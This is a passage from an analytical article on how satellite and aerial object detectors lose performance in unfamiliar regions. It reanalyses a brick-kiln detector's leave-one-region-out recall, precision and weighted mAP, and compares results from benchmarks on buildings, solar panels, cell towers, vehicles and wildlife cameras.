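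| Left-out region | Found | False alarms | Missed | Precision | Recall | Weighted mAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delhi | ~315 | ~420 | ~635 | 0.43 | 0.33 | 0.04 |
| Lucknow | ~225 | ~210 | ~275 | 0.52 | 0.45 | 0.32 |
| West Bengal | ~60 | ~80 | ~140 | 0.44 | 0.31 | 0.16 |
| Ahmedabad | ~20 | ~45 | ~130 | 0.28 | 0.12 | 0.18 |
| Pooled | 620 | 757 | 1,180 | 0.45 | 0.34 | |

Across the four tests, the detector found 620 kilns, missed 1,180 and raised 757 false alarms. It therefore missed 66% of the kilns (its exclusion error rate), and 55% of its detections were wrong (its inclusion error rate). If it had been used to map a new region and people had then deleted every wrong box, the map would still have lacked about two-thirds of the kilns.

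More than half of the kilns in the pooled figures are in Delhi. If each region counts equally, the average recall is 0.30 instead of 0.34, and the t-interval for that average runs from 0.09 to 0.52.

### More kilns in the test than in the dataset

Every labelled kiln in a test region is either found or missed, so the two counts should add up to the number of labelled kilns. They add up to 1,800, but the dataset contains 1,621. Of the 179 extra kilns, 166 are in Delhi, where the test had 949 kilns and the dataset had 783. The other three regions together had 851 in the test and 838 in the dataset.

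Overlapping tiles are the most obvious possible cause, because a kiln in the overlap appears in two tiles, or in four near a corner, and the scoring software counts it each time. With 640-pixel tiles that overlap by 64 pixels, a new tile starts every 576 pixels. The centre of a kiln then lies in (640 / 576)² = 1.23 tiles on average, so the test should contain about 23% more labels than there are kilns.

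The same calculation works on Sustainability Lab's later dataset, *SentinelKilnDB* (2025). Its tiles are 128 pixels wide and overlap by 30 pixels, so the expected number of labels per kiln is (128 / 98)² = 1.71. The dataset has 62,671 kilns. One published table lists 105,933 labelled boxes and another lists 97,648, or 1.69 and 1.56 per kiln.

In the four-region test, Delhi has 21% more labels than kilns, close to the 23% predicted from tile overlap. The other three regions have less than 2% more, although overlap should have added nearly 200 labels there. Labeling the same kiln in more than one tile is a good explanation for the surplus in Delhi, but it doesn't explain why the other regions have almost none. The group may have cut or filtered those regions' tiles differently.

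The extra labels make Delhi's recall uncertain. If all 166 are repeats and the detector missed every one, it found about 315 of 783 different kilns, a recall of 0.40. If it found every repeat instead, it found only about 149 different kilns, a recall of 0.19. Treating all 179 extra labels the same way puts the pooled recall between 0.27 and 0.38, so the detector missed most of the kilns in either case.

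Because the tiles overlap, about a fifth of kilns should lie in more than one tile. Unless the group kept neighbouring tiles together in the random split, the 0.71 partly measures detection of kilns that were also in the training data.

### What the weighted mAP measures

Instead of the usual plain average over classes, Patel and colleagues use a weighted average that gives rare types more influence. Weights in inverse proportion to the number of kilns of each type reproduce all six of their random-split averages to within about 0.01. With the numbers for the whole dataset, the 66 circular kilns get 83% of the weight, the 457 fixed-chimney kilns 12% and the 1,098 Zigzag kilns 5%. For YOLO11m:

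0.83 × 0.73 + 0.12 × 0.61 + 0.05 × 0.83 = 0.72

The published figure is 0.71. The weighting didn't affect the choice of model, since YOLO11m had the best or joint-best score on each kiln type. But most of the 0.71 depends on how well YOLO11m did on the few circular kilns in the test split.

The weighting causes more trouble when a region has hardly any kilns of one type. Computed from the test region's own kilns, it gives 94% of the weight in Delhi to two circular kilns, and 0.25% to the 746 Zigzag kilns. In Ahmedabad, a single Zigzag kiln gets 97%. Applying these weights to the detector's scores for each type gives the following averages, next to the published ones:

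| Left-out region | Recalculated | Published |
|---|---|---|
| Delhi | 0.007 | 0.04 |
| Lucknow | 0.31 | 0.32 |
| West Bengal | 0.14 | 0.16 |
| Ahmedabad | 0.007 | 0.18 |

Lucknow and West Bengal roughly agree, but Delhi and Ahmedabad don't. One possible reason is that the group took the weights from a larger set of kilns, such as all four regions together, but this is a guess. Those weights would not make Delhi's score much more informative, because a detector that found every Zigzag and fixed-chimney kiln there with no false alarms, but missed the two circular ones, would score 0.17.

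This explains why the detector found a third of Delhi's kilns but had a weighted mAP of only 0.04 there, and why Ahmedabad, with by far the worst recall, has a higher weighted mAP than Delhi. It also makes the fall in weighted mAP from 0.71 to between 0.04 and 0.32 a poor measure of how much worse the detector performed in the new regions. The counts at least measure the same thing in every region.

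### Kilns found but given the wrong type

Suppose the detector draws a good box around a fixed-chimney kiln but labels it Zigzag. Someone who wants a list of kilns to visit would count the kiln as found, but software that scores each type separately counts a false alarm for Zigzag and a miss for fixed-chimney.

Patel and colleagues don't state which rule they used for their counts. Their models come from the software company Ultralytics, whose library tabulates predicted types against true types. Ultralytics' *confusion matrix* page says that each row is a predicted class and each column a true class, with an extra row for objects that no box matched. A kiln detected as the wrong type counts as a miss if misses include every off-diagonal cell in its column, but not if they include only the extra row.

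Outside Delhi, found and missed kilns add up to 851, close to the 838 in the dataset. If the group had left kilns detected as the wrong type out of both counts, the sum would probably be well below 838. So the group most likely either ignored type, in which case the recall of 0.34 is the share of kilns located, or counted each wrong type as both a false alarm and a miss.

In the second case, the recall understates how many kilns the detector located. If a quarter of the 757 false alarms were real kilns labeled as the wrong type, the detector located 809 of the 1,800 kilns, giving a recall of 0.45 and a precision of 0.59 for location alone.

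Recall divided by precision is the number of boxes the detector drew per real kiln, which is an upper limit on the share of kilns it marked. In Ahmedabad it is 0.12 / 0.28 = 0.43, so even if every false alarm there was a real kiln labelled as the wrong type, the detector marked fewer than half of the kilns. The limit is 0.70 in West Bengal, 0.77 in Delhi and 0.87 in Lucknow. Type errors could therefore account for a large part of the misses in Lucknow, but most of those in Ahmedabad must be kilns that the detector didn't mark.

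The group's later work suggests that type errors are common. Sustainability Lab's *Benchmark Results* lists scores for a larger YOLO11 model on free Sentinel-2 images, including a "CA mAP₅₀" of 84.9. "CA" probably stands for "class-agnostic", meaning that the scoring ignores kiln type, because 84.9 is higher than the model's score on any of the three types (79.9, 66.0 and 59.8), and an average of those three scores could not exceed the highest. The gap is a rough sign of how often the model found a kiln but got its type wrong. Sentinel-2's 10-metre pixels probably make the types harder to distinguish than in the 4.77-metre images.

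Scores on the same page suggest that kilns are also harder to find in a new region when their type is ignored. The RT-DETR model scored 84.7 in Uttar Pradesh, the same as its type-blind score in the main results, and 61.5 in Dhaka. ConvNeXt's score fell from 51.0 to 7.1.

### Class mix and training volume

The four tests differ in the number of kilns available for training and in the mix of types, as well as in location:

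| Left-out region | Kilns left for training | Zigzag share in training | Zigzag share in test region | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delhi | 838 | 42% | 95% | 0.33 |
| Lucknow | 1,129 | 76% | 49% | 0.45 |
| West Bengal | 1,422 | 69% | 55% | 0.31 |
| Ahmedabad | 1,474 | 74% | 1% | 0.12 |

The amount of training data doesn't explain the ranking. The detector trained on the most kilns when Ahmedabad was the test region, and did worst there. Its recall was nearly three times as high when Delhi was the test region, even though it then had the fewest kilns to train on. It's unclear whether more labels would have raised recall in every region, though they might have, because the group didn't vary the amount of training data while keeping the test region fixed.

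Class mix looks like a better explanation for Ahmedabad. Three-quarters of the training kilns were Zigzag, and Ahmedabad has only one Zigzag kiln. Most of its kilns are fixed-chimney, but the detector still had 349 of those to learn from. When Delhi was left out, the detector had a similar number of examples of Delhi's main type, 352 Zigzag kilns. Yet it found 33% of the kilns in Delhi and 12% in Ahmedabad. Some of this gap may come from the other training kilns, because a detector trained mostly on Zigzag kilns may learn to score other types lower.

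The mix of kiln types in the test region can't fully explain the differences in recall. If the detector's recall for each type were the same in every region, Delhi's result would cap recall for Zigzag kilns at about 0.35, because almost all of its kilns are Zigzag. Ahmedabad's result would cap recall for fixed-chimney kilns at about 0.17. Lucknow has roughly equal numbers of these two types and a few circular kilns, so its recall could not be much above 0.25, but it was 0.45.

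So recall for at least one type changed from one test to another, possibly because the training sets differed. For example, the detector tested on Lucknow was trained on 857 Zigzag kilns, and the one tested on Delhi on only 352. Another possible cause is that the kilns and the land around them look different from region to region.

The West Bengal result is the best evidence for a difference in appearance or surroundings. Of the four regions, West Bengal has the mix of kiln types closest to that of its training set, and 1,422 kilns remained for training, yet the detector found only 31% of its kilns. In Lucknow, where the mismatch in types was larger and there were fewer training kilns, it found 45%. With 199 kilns in West Bengal and 492 in Lucknow, chance is unlikely to explain the gap. But West Bengal's kilns may be harder to see even for a detector trained on them, and only a matched in-region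 model could show whether they are.

Precision varied less between regions than recall did. Precision was lowest in Ahmedabad, which also has the fewest kilns per square kilometre. The section on finding out why objects are missed discusses this link.

### The missing in-region comparison

Patel and colleagues report only AP scores for the random split, which tests the detector in regions it was trained on. Sustainability Lab's page on the models gives no other scores for that split, so readers can't calculate how much precision or recall the detector lost by moving to a new region.

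The published results don't show whether moving the detector hurt recall more than precision, even though recall was lower than precision in all four regions. The answer depends on how the detector scored in familiar regions. If it had a precision of 0.80 and a recall of 0.60 there, to use invented figures, moving lowered precision by 0.35 and recall by 0.26. If it instead had a precision of 0.70 and a recall of 0.80, moving lowered precision by 0.25 and recall by 0.46. The published results fit both cases.

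Recall is lower than precision whenever a detector draws fewer boxes than there are objects. Here it drew 1,377 boxes for 1,800 labelled kilns. The number of boxes depends on the score threshold, and a low enough threshold might have made recall higher than precision by adding boxes, some on missed kilns and many on fields and buildings.

To settle the question, the group would need the precision and recall of a matched in-region model for each region. A separate count of kilns with the right location but the wrong type would show how many of the 1,180 misses the detector had located.

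## How large the drop is in other detection tasks

Patel and colleagues' kiln detector missed 66% of the kilns in regions it had not trained on. They published no precision or recall for the regions it had trained on, so readers can't tell how many of those misses were due to the change of region. Other researchers have tested detectors in both familiar and unfamiliar places, on objects from wheat heads to aircraft. Most report mAP or another single score, which shows how much overall performance drops but is a poor guide to how many more objects the detector misses.

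### Floods, hurricanes and climate zones

The most detailed scores come from RWDS (Real-World Distribution Shifts), a benchmark of three satellite image collections, each divided into domains. Al-Emadi, Yang and Ofli (2025) introduced it in *Benchmarking Object Detectors under Real-World Distribution Shifts in Satellite Imagery*.

The first collection divides images from xView, a public dataset with 30-centimetre pixels, into tropical, arid and temperate domains according to the climate zone at each image's coordinates. It includes only the classes with at least 30 examples in every zone, which reduces the number of classes from 60 to 16. The tests therefore exclude failures caused by a class missing from the training images, which can happen in real use.

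The other two collections come from xBD, a dataset of places struck by natural disasters in which each building has a damage grade. Al-Emadi and colleagues merged the four grades into two classes, damaged and undamaged, so a detector had to find each building and judge its condition. One collection compares floods in India with floods in the United States. In the other, each of four hurricanes (Florence, Michael, Harvey and Matthew) is a separate domain.

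They trained six detectors with default settings. Faster R-CNN and Mask R-CNN are long-established two-stage models, TOOD and DINO are newer, and Grounding DINO and GLIP build on models pretrained with both images and text. They trained each detector first on a single domain and then, where there were more than two domains, on all but one.

The table gives mAP50:95 on a scale of 0 to 100 for Faster R-CNN, one of the weakest of the six detectors, and Grounding DINO, one of the best. All results in a row use the same test images. "One other" is the average over detectors that were each trained on one domain other than the row's, and "all others" is a single detector trained on every domain except the row's.

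| Test images | Faster R-CNN: trained there | One other | All others | Grounding DINO: trained there | One other | All others |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tropical | 7.2 | 3.9 | 4.9 | 12.9 | 7.5 | 8.8 |
| Arid | 7.5 | 6.0 | 7.1 | 10.8 | 10.0 | 11.0 |
| Temperate | 7.7 | 3.4 | 4.1 | 13.1 | 7.1 | 9.3 |
| Floods, India | 4.5 | 1.3 | | 6.7 | 3.3 | |
| Floods, US | 25.5 | 1.8 | | 31.3 | 10.8 | |
| Florence | 34.5 | 8.6 | 12.7 | 39.3 | 17.4 | 28.2 |
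| Michael | 18.6 | 6.5 | 8.9 | 24.2 | 9.3 | 12.8 |
| Harvey | 25.1 | 3.7 | 5.2 | 31.0 | 7.7 | 9.4 |
| Matthew | 1.5 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 3.3 | 1.2 | 1.5 |

The largest loss is on the American flood images. Faster R-CNN scored 25.5 there after training on American floods and 1.8 after training on Indian ones, a loss of 93%. Grounding DINO's score fell from 31.3 to 10.8, a loss of 65%.

Distance may not be the only cause of the drop, because the Indian images seem to be poor training data. Detectors trained on them scored only 4.3 to 7.0 even on Indian test images, and the Indian training set has about a third fewer labelled buildings than the American one. When Al-Emadi and colleagues trained Faster R-CNN on both countries at once, it scored 25.2 on the American images and 4.5 on the Indian ones, almost exactly what it scored on each country's images after training on that country alone.

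Part of Grounding DINO's drop came from less accurate boxes. On the American images, its mAP50 fell by 54%, from 67.7 to 31.3, while its mAP75, which requires a closer fit, fell by 80%, from 25.8 to 5.1. Faster R-CNN lost more than 90% on both measures, so less accurate boxes can't be the main reason for its drop.

When detectors were trained on one domain and tested on another, the median drop across all six detectors and every test domain was 44% between climate zones, 70% between Indian and American floods, and 70% between hurricanes. The hurricane domains are much closer together than India and the United States, so geographic distance poorly predicts the size of the drop. The hurricane sets also differ in how many buildings are damaged, with 21% of the labelled buildings in the Florence training images damaged and 82% in the Matthew images.

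The Matthew percentages mean little because even detectors trained on Matthew scored only between 1.5 and 3.7 on its test images. Al-Emadi and colleagues suspect that label noise or class imbalance caused these low scores.

The drops in score on the other domains may be somewhat overstated because of how the team split each domain into training and test images. Their procedure picks images by how many objects of each class they contain and ignores location, so neighbouring images can end up on both sides of the split, which would raise the in-region scores. Small differences between scores are also weak evidence, because the team trained around 100 detectors, about as many as there were combinations of detector and training set, and so could not have repeated the runs with different random seeds.

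### One training domain or several

Training on several domains reduced the median performance drop from 44% to 32% between climate zones and from 70% to about 60% between hurricanes. GLIP had the clearest gain, averaging 19.0 on the Florence images after training on one other hurricane and scoring 30.7 after training on all three others.

The multi-domain percentages come from a comparison close to the matched in-region model. For Florence, for example, the in-region score is the average for detectors trained on Florence and two other hurricanes, and the out-of-region score is for the detector trained on the three others. Both kinds of detector trained on three hurricanes and were tested on the same Florence images. (The section on designing a test followed the paper's wording and said these scores came from different images, but the full grids in the supplement show that they came from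 the same ones.) The amount of training data is not matched exactly, since Harvey has more than three times as many labelled buildings as Florence.

Averaging results from single training domains can overstate the benefit of training on several. GLIP's score of 19.0 on Florence is the average of 26.3 after training on Harvey, 17.9 after Michael and 12.8 after Matthew. Training on all three hurricanes gains 11.7 points over that average, but only 4.4 over training on Harvey alone.

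A harder test is to compare each multi-domain detector with the best single-domain one. Across climate zones, the multi-domain detector did better in 15 of 18 comparisons. Across hurricanes, it did better in 11 of 24, worse in 11 and the same in 2. Nobody knows in advance which single region will be best to train on, so training on all of them is still the safer choice, but for the hurricanes the main benefit was avoiding a poor choice of training region.

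Training on a region's own labels does not always give the best results there. Grounding DINO scored 11.4 on the arid images after training on temperate ones, and 10.8 after training on arid ones. GLIP also did slightly better on the arid images after temperate training. The temperate training set has 124,717 labelled objects and the arid one 43,272, so the extra data probably made up for the unfamiliar landscape.

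Transfer can also work better in one direction than the other. On Florence images, GLIP trained on Harvey reached 64% of the score it reached when trained on Florence. When it was trained on Florence and tested on Harvey, the equivalent figure was 27%.

### Finding objects and naming them

A fall in mAP can come from missed objects, false alarms, badly placed boxes or wrong classes. Al-Emadi and colleagues separated these errors for one pair of domains, with detectors trained on tropical images and tested on arid ones. They used TIDE, a program that sorts errors into types and estimates how much each type lowers mAP.

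Assigning objects the wrong class caused the largest loss for all three detectors in this analysis. The second-largest loss came from false alarms on background for Grounding DINO and GLIP, and from missed objects for Faster R-CNN, which missed more objects than the other two.

This is weak evidence that detectors seldom miss objects in new regions. The arid zone had the smallest losses in the benchmark, and a detector choosing among 16 classes has many chances to pick the wrong one. Faster R-CNN and Grounding DINO also made many class errors when trained and tested on arid images, so the move to a new zone did not cause all of them. The team published no such breakdown for the move from India to the United States, where the losses were largest. In some sample images they printed, detectors trained elsewhere overlooked buildings, but the team deliberately chose images with few objects.

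Wildlife cameras make it easier to study a change of location without a change in the objects themselves. Biologists fix these cameras in place, and heat or movement triggers them. *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018) used 57,868 images from 20 cameras in the American Southwest. All 20 photographed the same species in the same region, so the main differences between them were the background, the lighting and the type of camera. Moving from one of these cameras to another is a much smaller change than moving from one country to another.

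"Recognition in Terra Incognita" trained species classifiers on images from ten cameras. It tested them on images taken by the same cameras on odd-numbered days, which were left out of training, and on images from nine new cameras. One more camera was used for validation. A classifier given the whole image had an error rate of 19.1% at the familiar cameras and 41.0% at the new ones. When a classifier was given only the part of the image inside a human-drawn box around the animal, it no longer had to find the animal, but its error rate still rose from 8.1% to 19.6%.

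Beery and colleagues concluded that detectors and classifiers both generalise poorly to new cameras, and that classifiers generalise worse. A change in the species mix probably doesn't explain the classifiers' losses, because the overall mix was similar at familiar and new cameras. Beery and colleagues estimated that a classifier would need about 20 times as many training examples to reach the same error rate at new cameras as at familiar ones.

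These figures look worse than those from RWDS partly because Beery and colleagues report the relative change in error, describing a rise from 8.1% to 19.6% as a 140% increase. Measured as accuracy, the same change is a fall from 91.9% to 80.4%, a loss of 12%. Results from different studies have to be converted to the same scale before they can be compared.

The wildlife result and the RWDS breakdown suggest that a kiln map of a new region will be less reliable for kiln types than for kiln locations, but neither shows that the map will include every kiln.

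### Brick kilns in four countries

*SentinelKilnDB*, the larger kiln dataset, allows tests over much longer distances than Patel and colleagues' four regions do. Its 62,671 kilns are in India, Bangladesh, Pakistan and Afghanistan. Sustainability Lab published mAP50 scores for five detectors in Uttar Pradesh, Punjab and Dhaka. It also published a leave-one-country-out test, which trained the detectors on India, Bangladesh and Pakistan and tested them on Afghanistan.

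| Detector | Uttar Pradesh | Punjab | Dhaka | Afghanistan (trained on the other three countries) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RT-DETR | 84.7 | 75.6 | 61.5 | 49.9 |
| YOLOv8L-Worldv2 | 83.1 | 68.8 | 59.6 | 46.3 |
| YOLOv11L | 79.5 | 67.8 | 51.5 | 75.0 |
| RoI Transformer | 63.8 | 27.2 | 13.7 | 41.7 |
| ConvNeXt | 51.0 | 16.7 | 7.1 | 35.2 |

Uttar Pradesh is probably the familiar region, because three of the five scores there are identical to the detectors' in-region results on the same page. The other two are lower, with YOLOv11L at 79.5 instead of 84.9 and RoI Transformer at 63.8 instead of 70.7.

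According to the page's summary, detectors lose 15 to 25% when moved between regions, but this doesn't match the page's own scores. Between Uttar Pradesh and Dhaka, the three strongest detectors lost 27 to 35% and the two weakest lost 79 and 86%. Between Uttar Pradesh and Punjab, the losses ranged from 11 to 67%. Even if the summary means percentage points, only two of these ten losses fall between 15 and 25 points.

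The choice of detector therefore mattered at least as much as the choice of region. RT-DETR and RoI Transformer were 21 points apart in Uttar Pradesh and 48 points apart in Dhaka. Someone who picked a detector by its in-region score would still have picked a good one for Dhaka, but would have had little idea how much the gap between detectors would widen.

YOLOv11L came third in Dhaka but scored 75.0 in the Afghan test, about 25 points ahead of the next detector. The way Sustainability Lab collected its labels may have helped YOLOv11L. According to the dataset page, the lab first trained a YOLOv11L model on 30,638 kilns in five Indian states and ran it over the other areas. People then checked the detections, and the lab repeated the cycle until it had the full dataset.

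The labels outside those five states therefore consist mostly of kilns that a YOLOv11L model had found. A kiln that the model missed has no label, so if another detector finds it, the detection counts as a false alarm. This would favour a new YOLOv11L over other designs. But it can't fully explain YOLOv11L's advantage, because YOLOv11L had no such advantage in Dhaka, where the labels came from the same process. All the detectors' scores in the newer areas may also be too high, since the kilns that are hardest to detect are the most likely to be missing from the labels.

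The Afghan result comes from few kilns with little variety, since the dataset has only 609 in Afghanistan and 608 of them are fixed-chimney. There is also no in-region score for Afghanistan, so it is unclear whether a score of 50 there is due to difficult images or the lack of Afghan training data.

### Solar panels, cell towers, vehicles and aircraft

In *The poor generalization of deep convolutional networks to aerial imagery* (2017), Wang, Camilo and colleagues trained networks to find solar arrays in one of two nearby American cities and tested them in the other. Performance could drop substantially even over that short distance.

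In *Enabling Decision-Support Systems through Automated Cell Tower Detection* (2023), Krell, Gleave and colleagues looked for cell towers in satellite images of 26 African countries. A detector trained on a random 80% of the images reached an AP50 of 81.2 on the rest. They then divided the area into three latitude bands and, separately, three longitude bands, each with about the same number of towers. They trained a detector on each band and tested it on all three bands in that division.

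Detectors trained on a single band of latitude scored lower than the all-Africa detector even when tested in their own band. They scored 70.5 against 78.1 in the north, 77.5 against 84.8 in the middle, and 74.4 against 81.5 in the south. Krell and colleagues attribute this loss of 7 to 8 points to the amount of training data, since each band had about a third of the labels. Comparing a one-band detector in a new band with the all-Africa detector would wrongly count that loss as an effect of geography.

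The detectors' performance dropped more outside their own band, and most when the test images came from the northern or middle band. Krell and colleagues suggest that desert backgrounds, such as those in the Horn of Africa, make the thin lattice of a mast hard to see. This fits the latitude results. Their explanation of the longitude results refers to the "upper" band, but their table of coordinates places the Horn in the "lower" one, so either the band names or the explanation must be wrong.

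Two studies of vehicles and aircraft report the percentage gain from training a detector on images from the test region. *Adapting Vehicle Detectors for Aerial Imagery to Unseen Domains with Weak Supervision* (2025) used aerial images from Selwyn in New Zealand and from Utah. Four detectors trained in Utah had an AP50 at least 25.7% higher on Utah test images than the same detectors trained in New Zealand. The test images came from one of seven areas in Utah, and no training images came from that area, so the in-region score is free of the leakage between neighbouring images that may affect RWDS.

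Van Etten's *Synthesizing Robustness YOLTv4 Results Part 2* tested an aircraft detector on satellite images of 75 airfields, 30 of which also appeared in the training images on other days. The detector's F1 score, which combines precision and recall into one number, was 43% higher at those 30 airfields than at the other 45. The difference was small for most types of aircraft but large for a few, such as the Xian H-6 bomber. The two groups contain different airfields, so some of the gap may come from one group being harder.

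These percentages are relative to the out-of-region score, while those in RWDS are relative to the in-region score. A detector that scores 43% higher at familiar airfields than at new ones loses 30% of its in-region score at the new ones. Calculated the same way, the vehicle detectors lost at least 20%.

*WILDS* reports a similar loss, 22%, in its matched wheat-head comparison. The score is hits divided by the sum of hits, false alarms and misses, so it also combines both kinds of error.

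### Cases with little or no drop

A detector can do nearly as well on a new continent as on the one it was trained on. *Delineate Anything Flow* (2025) presents a model that outlines farm fields, trained on images from nine European countries. A separate test set had four image patches from each of 100 countries. The model's mAP50 was 0.332 in Europe and nearly as high in North America (0.317) and Latin America (0.314), but lower in Africa (0.251) and lowest in Asia and Oceania (0.161).

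The developers conclude that the differences follow the complexity of the landscape, not whether the region was in the training data. The two American scores support this conclusion. The developers attribute the lower scores in Africa, Asia and Oceania to small, fragmented fields with weak boundaries, which are hard for any model to outline. But such fields are probably also rarer in the European training images, so difficulty and unfamiliarity would lower scores in the same places. Testing a model trained on Asian fields on the same Asian test patches would separate the two effects, but the developers give no such score.

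Large and varied training sets may also make detectors more robust. *LEVIRDet* (2026) introduces a detector trained on a very large collection of satellite and aerial images with 159 categories. The detector had the highest mAP of six models on four benchmarks it was not trained on.

This comparison doesn't measure a geographic drop. The outside benchmarks may show places that were also in the training data, such as the same airports, and there is no score for a detector trained on the benchmarks' own images under the same conditions. The comparison also uses each model's best result across a range of thresholds, and choosing the best threshold in a new region would require labels.

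Part of any loss between two datasets may also come from differences in how they define their classes, as Chakraborty and colleagues point out.

### Does recall fall further than precision?

The table gives the loss in each main result as a share of the in-region score. In rows marked "yes", the in-region and out-of-region detectors were tested on the same images, so the loss can't be due to a difference in image difficulty.

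| Objects | Change of place | Score | In region | Out of region | Loss | Same test images? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buildings, US floods (Grounding DINO) | Trained in India | mAP50:95 | 31.3 | 10.8 | 65% | Yes |
| Buildings, Harvey (Grounding DINO) | Trained on three other hurricanes | mAP50:95 | 32.2 | 9.4 | 71% | Yes |
| 16 classes, temperate zone (Grounding DINO) | Trained on two other zones | mAP50:95 | 13.1 | 9.3 | 29% | Yes |
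| Wheat heads | Trained on other photo sessions | Accuracy | 63.3 | 49.6 | 22% | Yes |
| Vehicles | Trained in New Zealand, tested in Utah | AP50 | | | At least 20% | Yes |
| Aircraft | New airfields | F1 | | | 30% | No |
| Brick kilns (RT-DETR) | Uttar Pradesh to Dhaka | mAP50 | 84.7 | 61.5 | 27% | No |
| Field outlines | Europe to North America | mAP50 | 33.2 | 31.7 | 5% | No |
| Field outlines | Europe to Asia and Oceania | mAP50 | 33.2 | 16.1 | 52% | No |
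| People, seen from drones | New blocks of ground | Recall | 32.7 | 12.3 | 62% | No |

Losses of 20 to 30% are common in this table. Losses above 60% are not rare, and they occur mostly with damaged buildings, where the detector must also judge a building's condition.

None of these studies reports both precision and recall inside and outside the training region, so they can't show whether recall generally falls further than precision. The four-region kiln test reports both measures outside the training region but neither inside it.

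The mAP scores can't replace the missing recall figures, because AP sets only a lower limit on the highest recall a detector can reach. Grounding DINO scored an mAP50 of 67.7 on the American flood images, so it could find at least 67.7% of the buildings, averaged over the two classes. After training in India it scored 31.3, so it could find at least 31.3%. It may have found many more but also raised enough false alarms to lower its score.

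The drone test in the last row comes closest to showing whether recall or precision falls more, because it also measured false alarms, which rose from 0.11 to 0.18 per frame. Calculating precision from these rates requires the number of people per frame. If there were five in each test, precision fell from 0.94 to 0.77, less than recall did. If there was only one, precision fell from 0.75 to 0.41, more than recall did. The two falls would be equal with between three and four people per frame. With either one or five people per frame, recall fell by a larger proportion of its starting value than precision did.

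The measured drop also depends on how the threshold is set. If a tester had set it to keep the drone detector at its target of 0.1 false alarms per frame on the test images, nearly all of the loss would have appeared as missed people. Lowering the threshold enough to keep recall constant would have made all of the loss appear as false alarms.

Precision can also fall because targets are rarer in the test images than in the validation images, even if the detector recognises them equally well. De Senneville, Bou and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Large Scale Geostatistical Methane Monitoring with Part-based Object Detection*, looked for bio-digesters, farm plants that turn manure and crop waste into gas. They trained on 163 images with digesters from the Grand Est region of France, excluding the department of Marne, which they kept for the test. Their validation set had 40 images with a digester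 and 400 without. The test covered all of Marne, with 27 images that had a digester and 5,069 that didn't.

A hypothetical detector that finds 80% of digesters and raises a false alarm on 2% of empty images would score 32 hits and 8 false alarms on the validation images, a precision of 0.80. In the Marne it would score about 22 hits and 101 false alarms, a precision of 0.18. Its recall would be 0.80 in both tests. A tester therefore needs to give both tests the same proportion of empty images before comparing the fall in precision with the fall in recall.

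## Finding out why objects are missed

Recall in a left-out region measures the share of objects the detector found there, but not why it missed the rest. The detector may have scored a kiln just below the threshold, given it the wrong type, drawn a badly fitting box or drawn no box at all. Each failure needs a different remedy, so the first step in reducing misses is to find out which failure is most common.

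### Lower scores in unfamiliar places

A detector gives a high score to a box that contains cues it learned in training, such as the outline of a kiln or the colour of the ground around it. In a new region some of these cues may be missing or look different, so real objects score lower. Background such as fields and houses has few of these cues and may score no higher than before. If the threshold stays the same, more real objects fall below it while the number of false alarms barely changes, so recall drops much further than precision.

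An experiment with solar panels shows this pattern clearly. Kasmi, Dubus and colleagues (2024), in *Space-scale Exploration of the Poor Reliability of Deep Learning Models*, used a collection in which 7,686 solar installations appear twice, once in images from Google and once in images from IGN, the French mapping agency. They trained a classifier on Google images reduced to 20 cm per pixel. A classifier of this kind draws no boxes and only decides whether an image contains a panel. They then changed one thing at a time:

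| Test images | What changed | Share of panels found | False alarm rate on images without panels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, 20 cm | Nothing | 0.99 | 0.02 |
| Google, 10 cm | Resolution | 0.81 | 0.00 |
| Google, 20 cm, outside France | Place | 0.99 | 0.02 |
| IGN, 20 cm | Image provider | 0.32 | 0.03 |

The classifier missed 68% of the panels with the new provider and 1% with the old one, although the installations were the same. The false alarm rate rose by one percentage point.

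*Can We Reliably Improve the Robustness to Image Acquisition of Remote Sensing*, an earlier paper by Kasmi, Dubus and colleagues (2023), reports results on 4,321 IGN images, of which 1,901 contain panels. A classifier trained on Google images found 566 of the 1,901 and raised 99 false alarms, a precision of 0.85 and a recall of 0.30. A classifier trained on IGN images found 1,818 and raised 428 false alarms, a precision of 0.81 and a recall of 0.96. The classifier trained on Google images was slightly more precise, but it found less than a third as many of the images with panels.

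The team also compared the classifier's output for the two images of each installation. The output tended to change more when the coarse structure of the images differed more (the correlation between similarity and change was −0.41). In one example, a detail that had mattered most in the Google image was no longer visible in the IGN image, and the classifier missed the panel. Training on blurred images, which kept the classifier from relying on fine detail, raised the number of panels found to 1,855 but the number of false alarms to 1,224. (Both papers describe this as a fall in recall to 0.6, but the counts give a recall of 0.98 and a precision of 0.60.)

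The experiment found no effect of geography, but Kasmi and colleagues think it understates the effect because the test sites outside France are close to the border. The experiment does show that a change of image provider alone can cause a drop in performance as large as those in leave-one-region-out tests. If the images of a left-out region come from a different provider, the tester should also run the detector on that provider's images of a region it was trained on.

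Ranalli and Zech, in *Generalizability of Neural Network-based Identification of PV in Aerial Images*, report both precision and recall inside and outside the training region, which the studies in the previous section do not. They took 1,000 image tiles from each of six collections of solar panels (two from California, two from France, one from Germany and one from New York), trained a model on each and tested every model on all six. They scored individual pixels, not boxes. On average, precision fell from 0.84 on a model's own collection to 0.56 on the others, and recall fell from 0.82 to 0.34.

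Recall fell further than precision in 21 of the 30 pairings of a model with an unfamiliar collection, relative to a model trained on that collection. Seven of the nine exceptions involved models trained in California. The Fresno model marked 59% of the panel area in the German images, but only 7% of the pixels it marked were panels. A new background can therefore cause many false alarms as well as misses. Precision probably fell further than measured, because Ranalli and Zech left out tiles without panels, where every marked pixel would have been a false alarm. The collections differ in resolution and provider as well as place.

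Driving detectors can also miss far more objects than they falsely report. Taylor, Picón and Dhakal (2026), in *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving*, summarise a 2023 experiment in which Kemal Oksuz and colleagues trained a detector on one collection of street images and tested it on another. They chose the score thresholds using images like the training ones. On the new collection, the detector missed 58.1% of the objects, and 13.2% of its detections were wrong. A box needed an IoU of only 0.1 to count as correct, so badly fitting boxes can explain few of the misses.

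### How the density of objects changes precision

As the bio-digester example in the previous section showed, precision depends on how common the objects are as well as on the detector. Hoiem, Chodpathumwan and Dai, in *Diagnosing Error in Object Detectors*, write it in terms of recall, the number of objects and the number of false alarms. Dividing both numbers by the area searched gives

precision = R·n / (R·n + f)

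where R is recall, n is the number of objects per km² and f is the number of false alarms per km².

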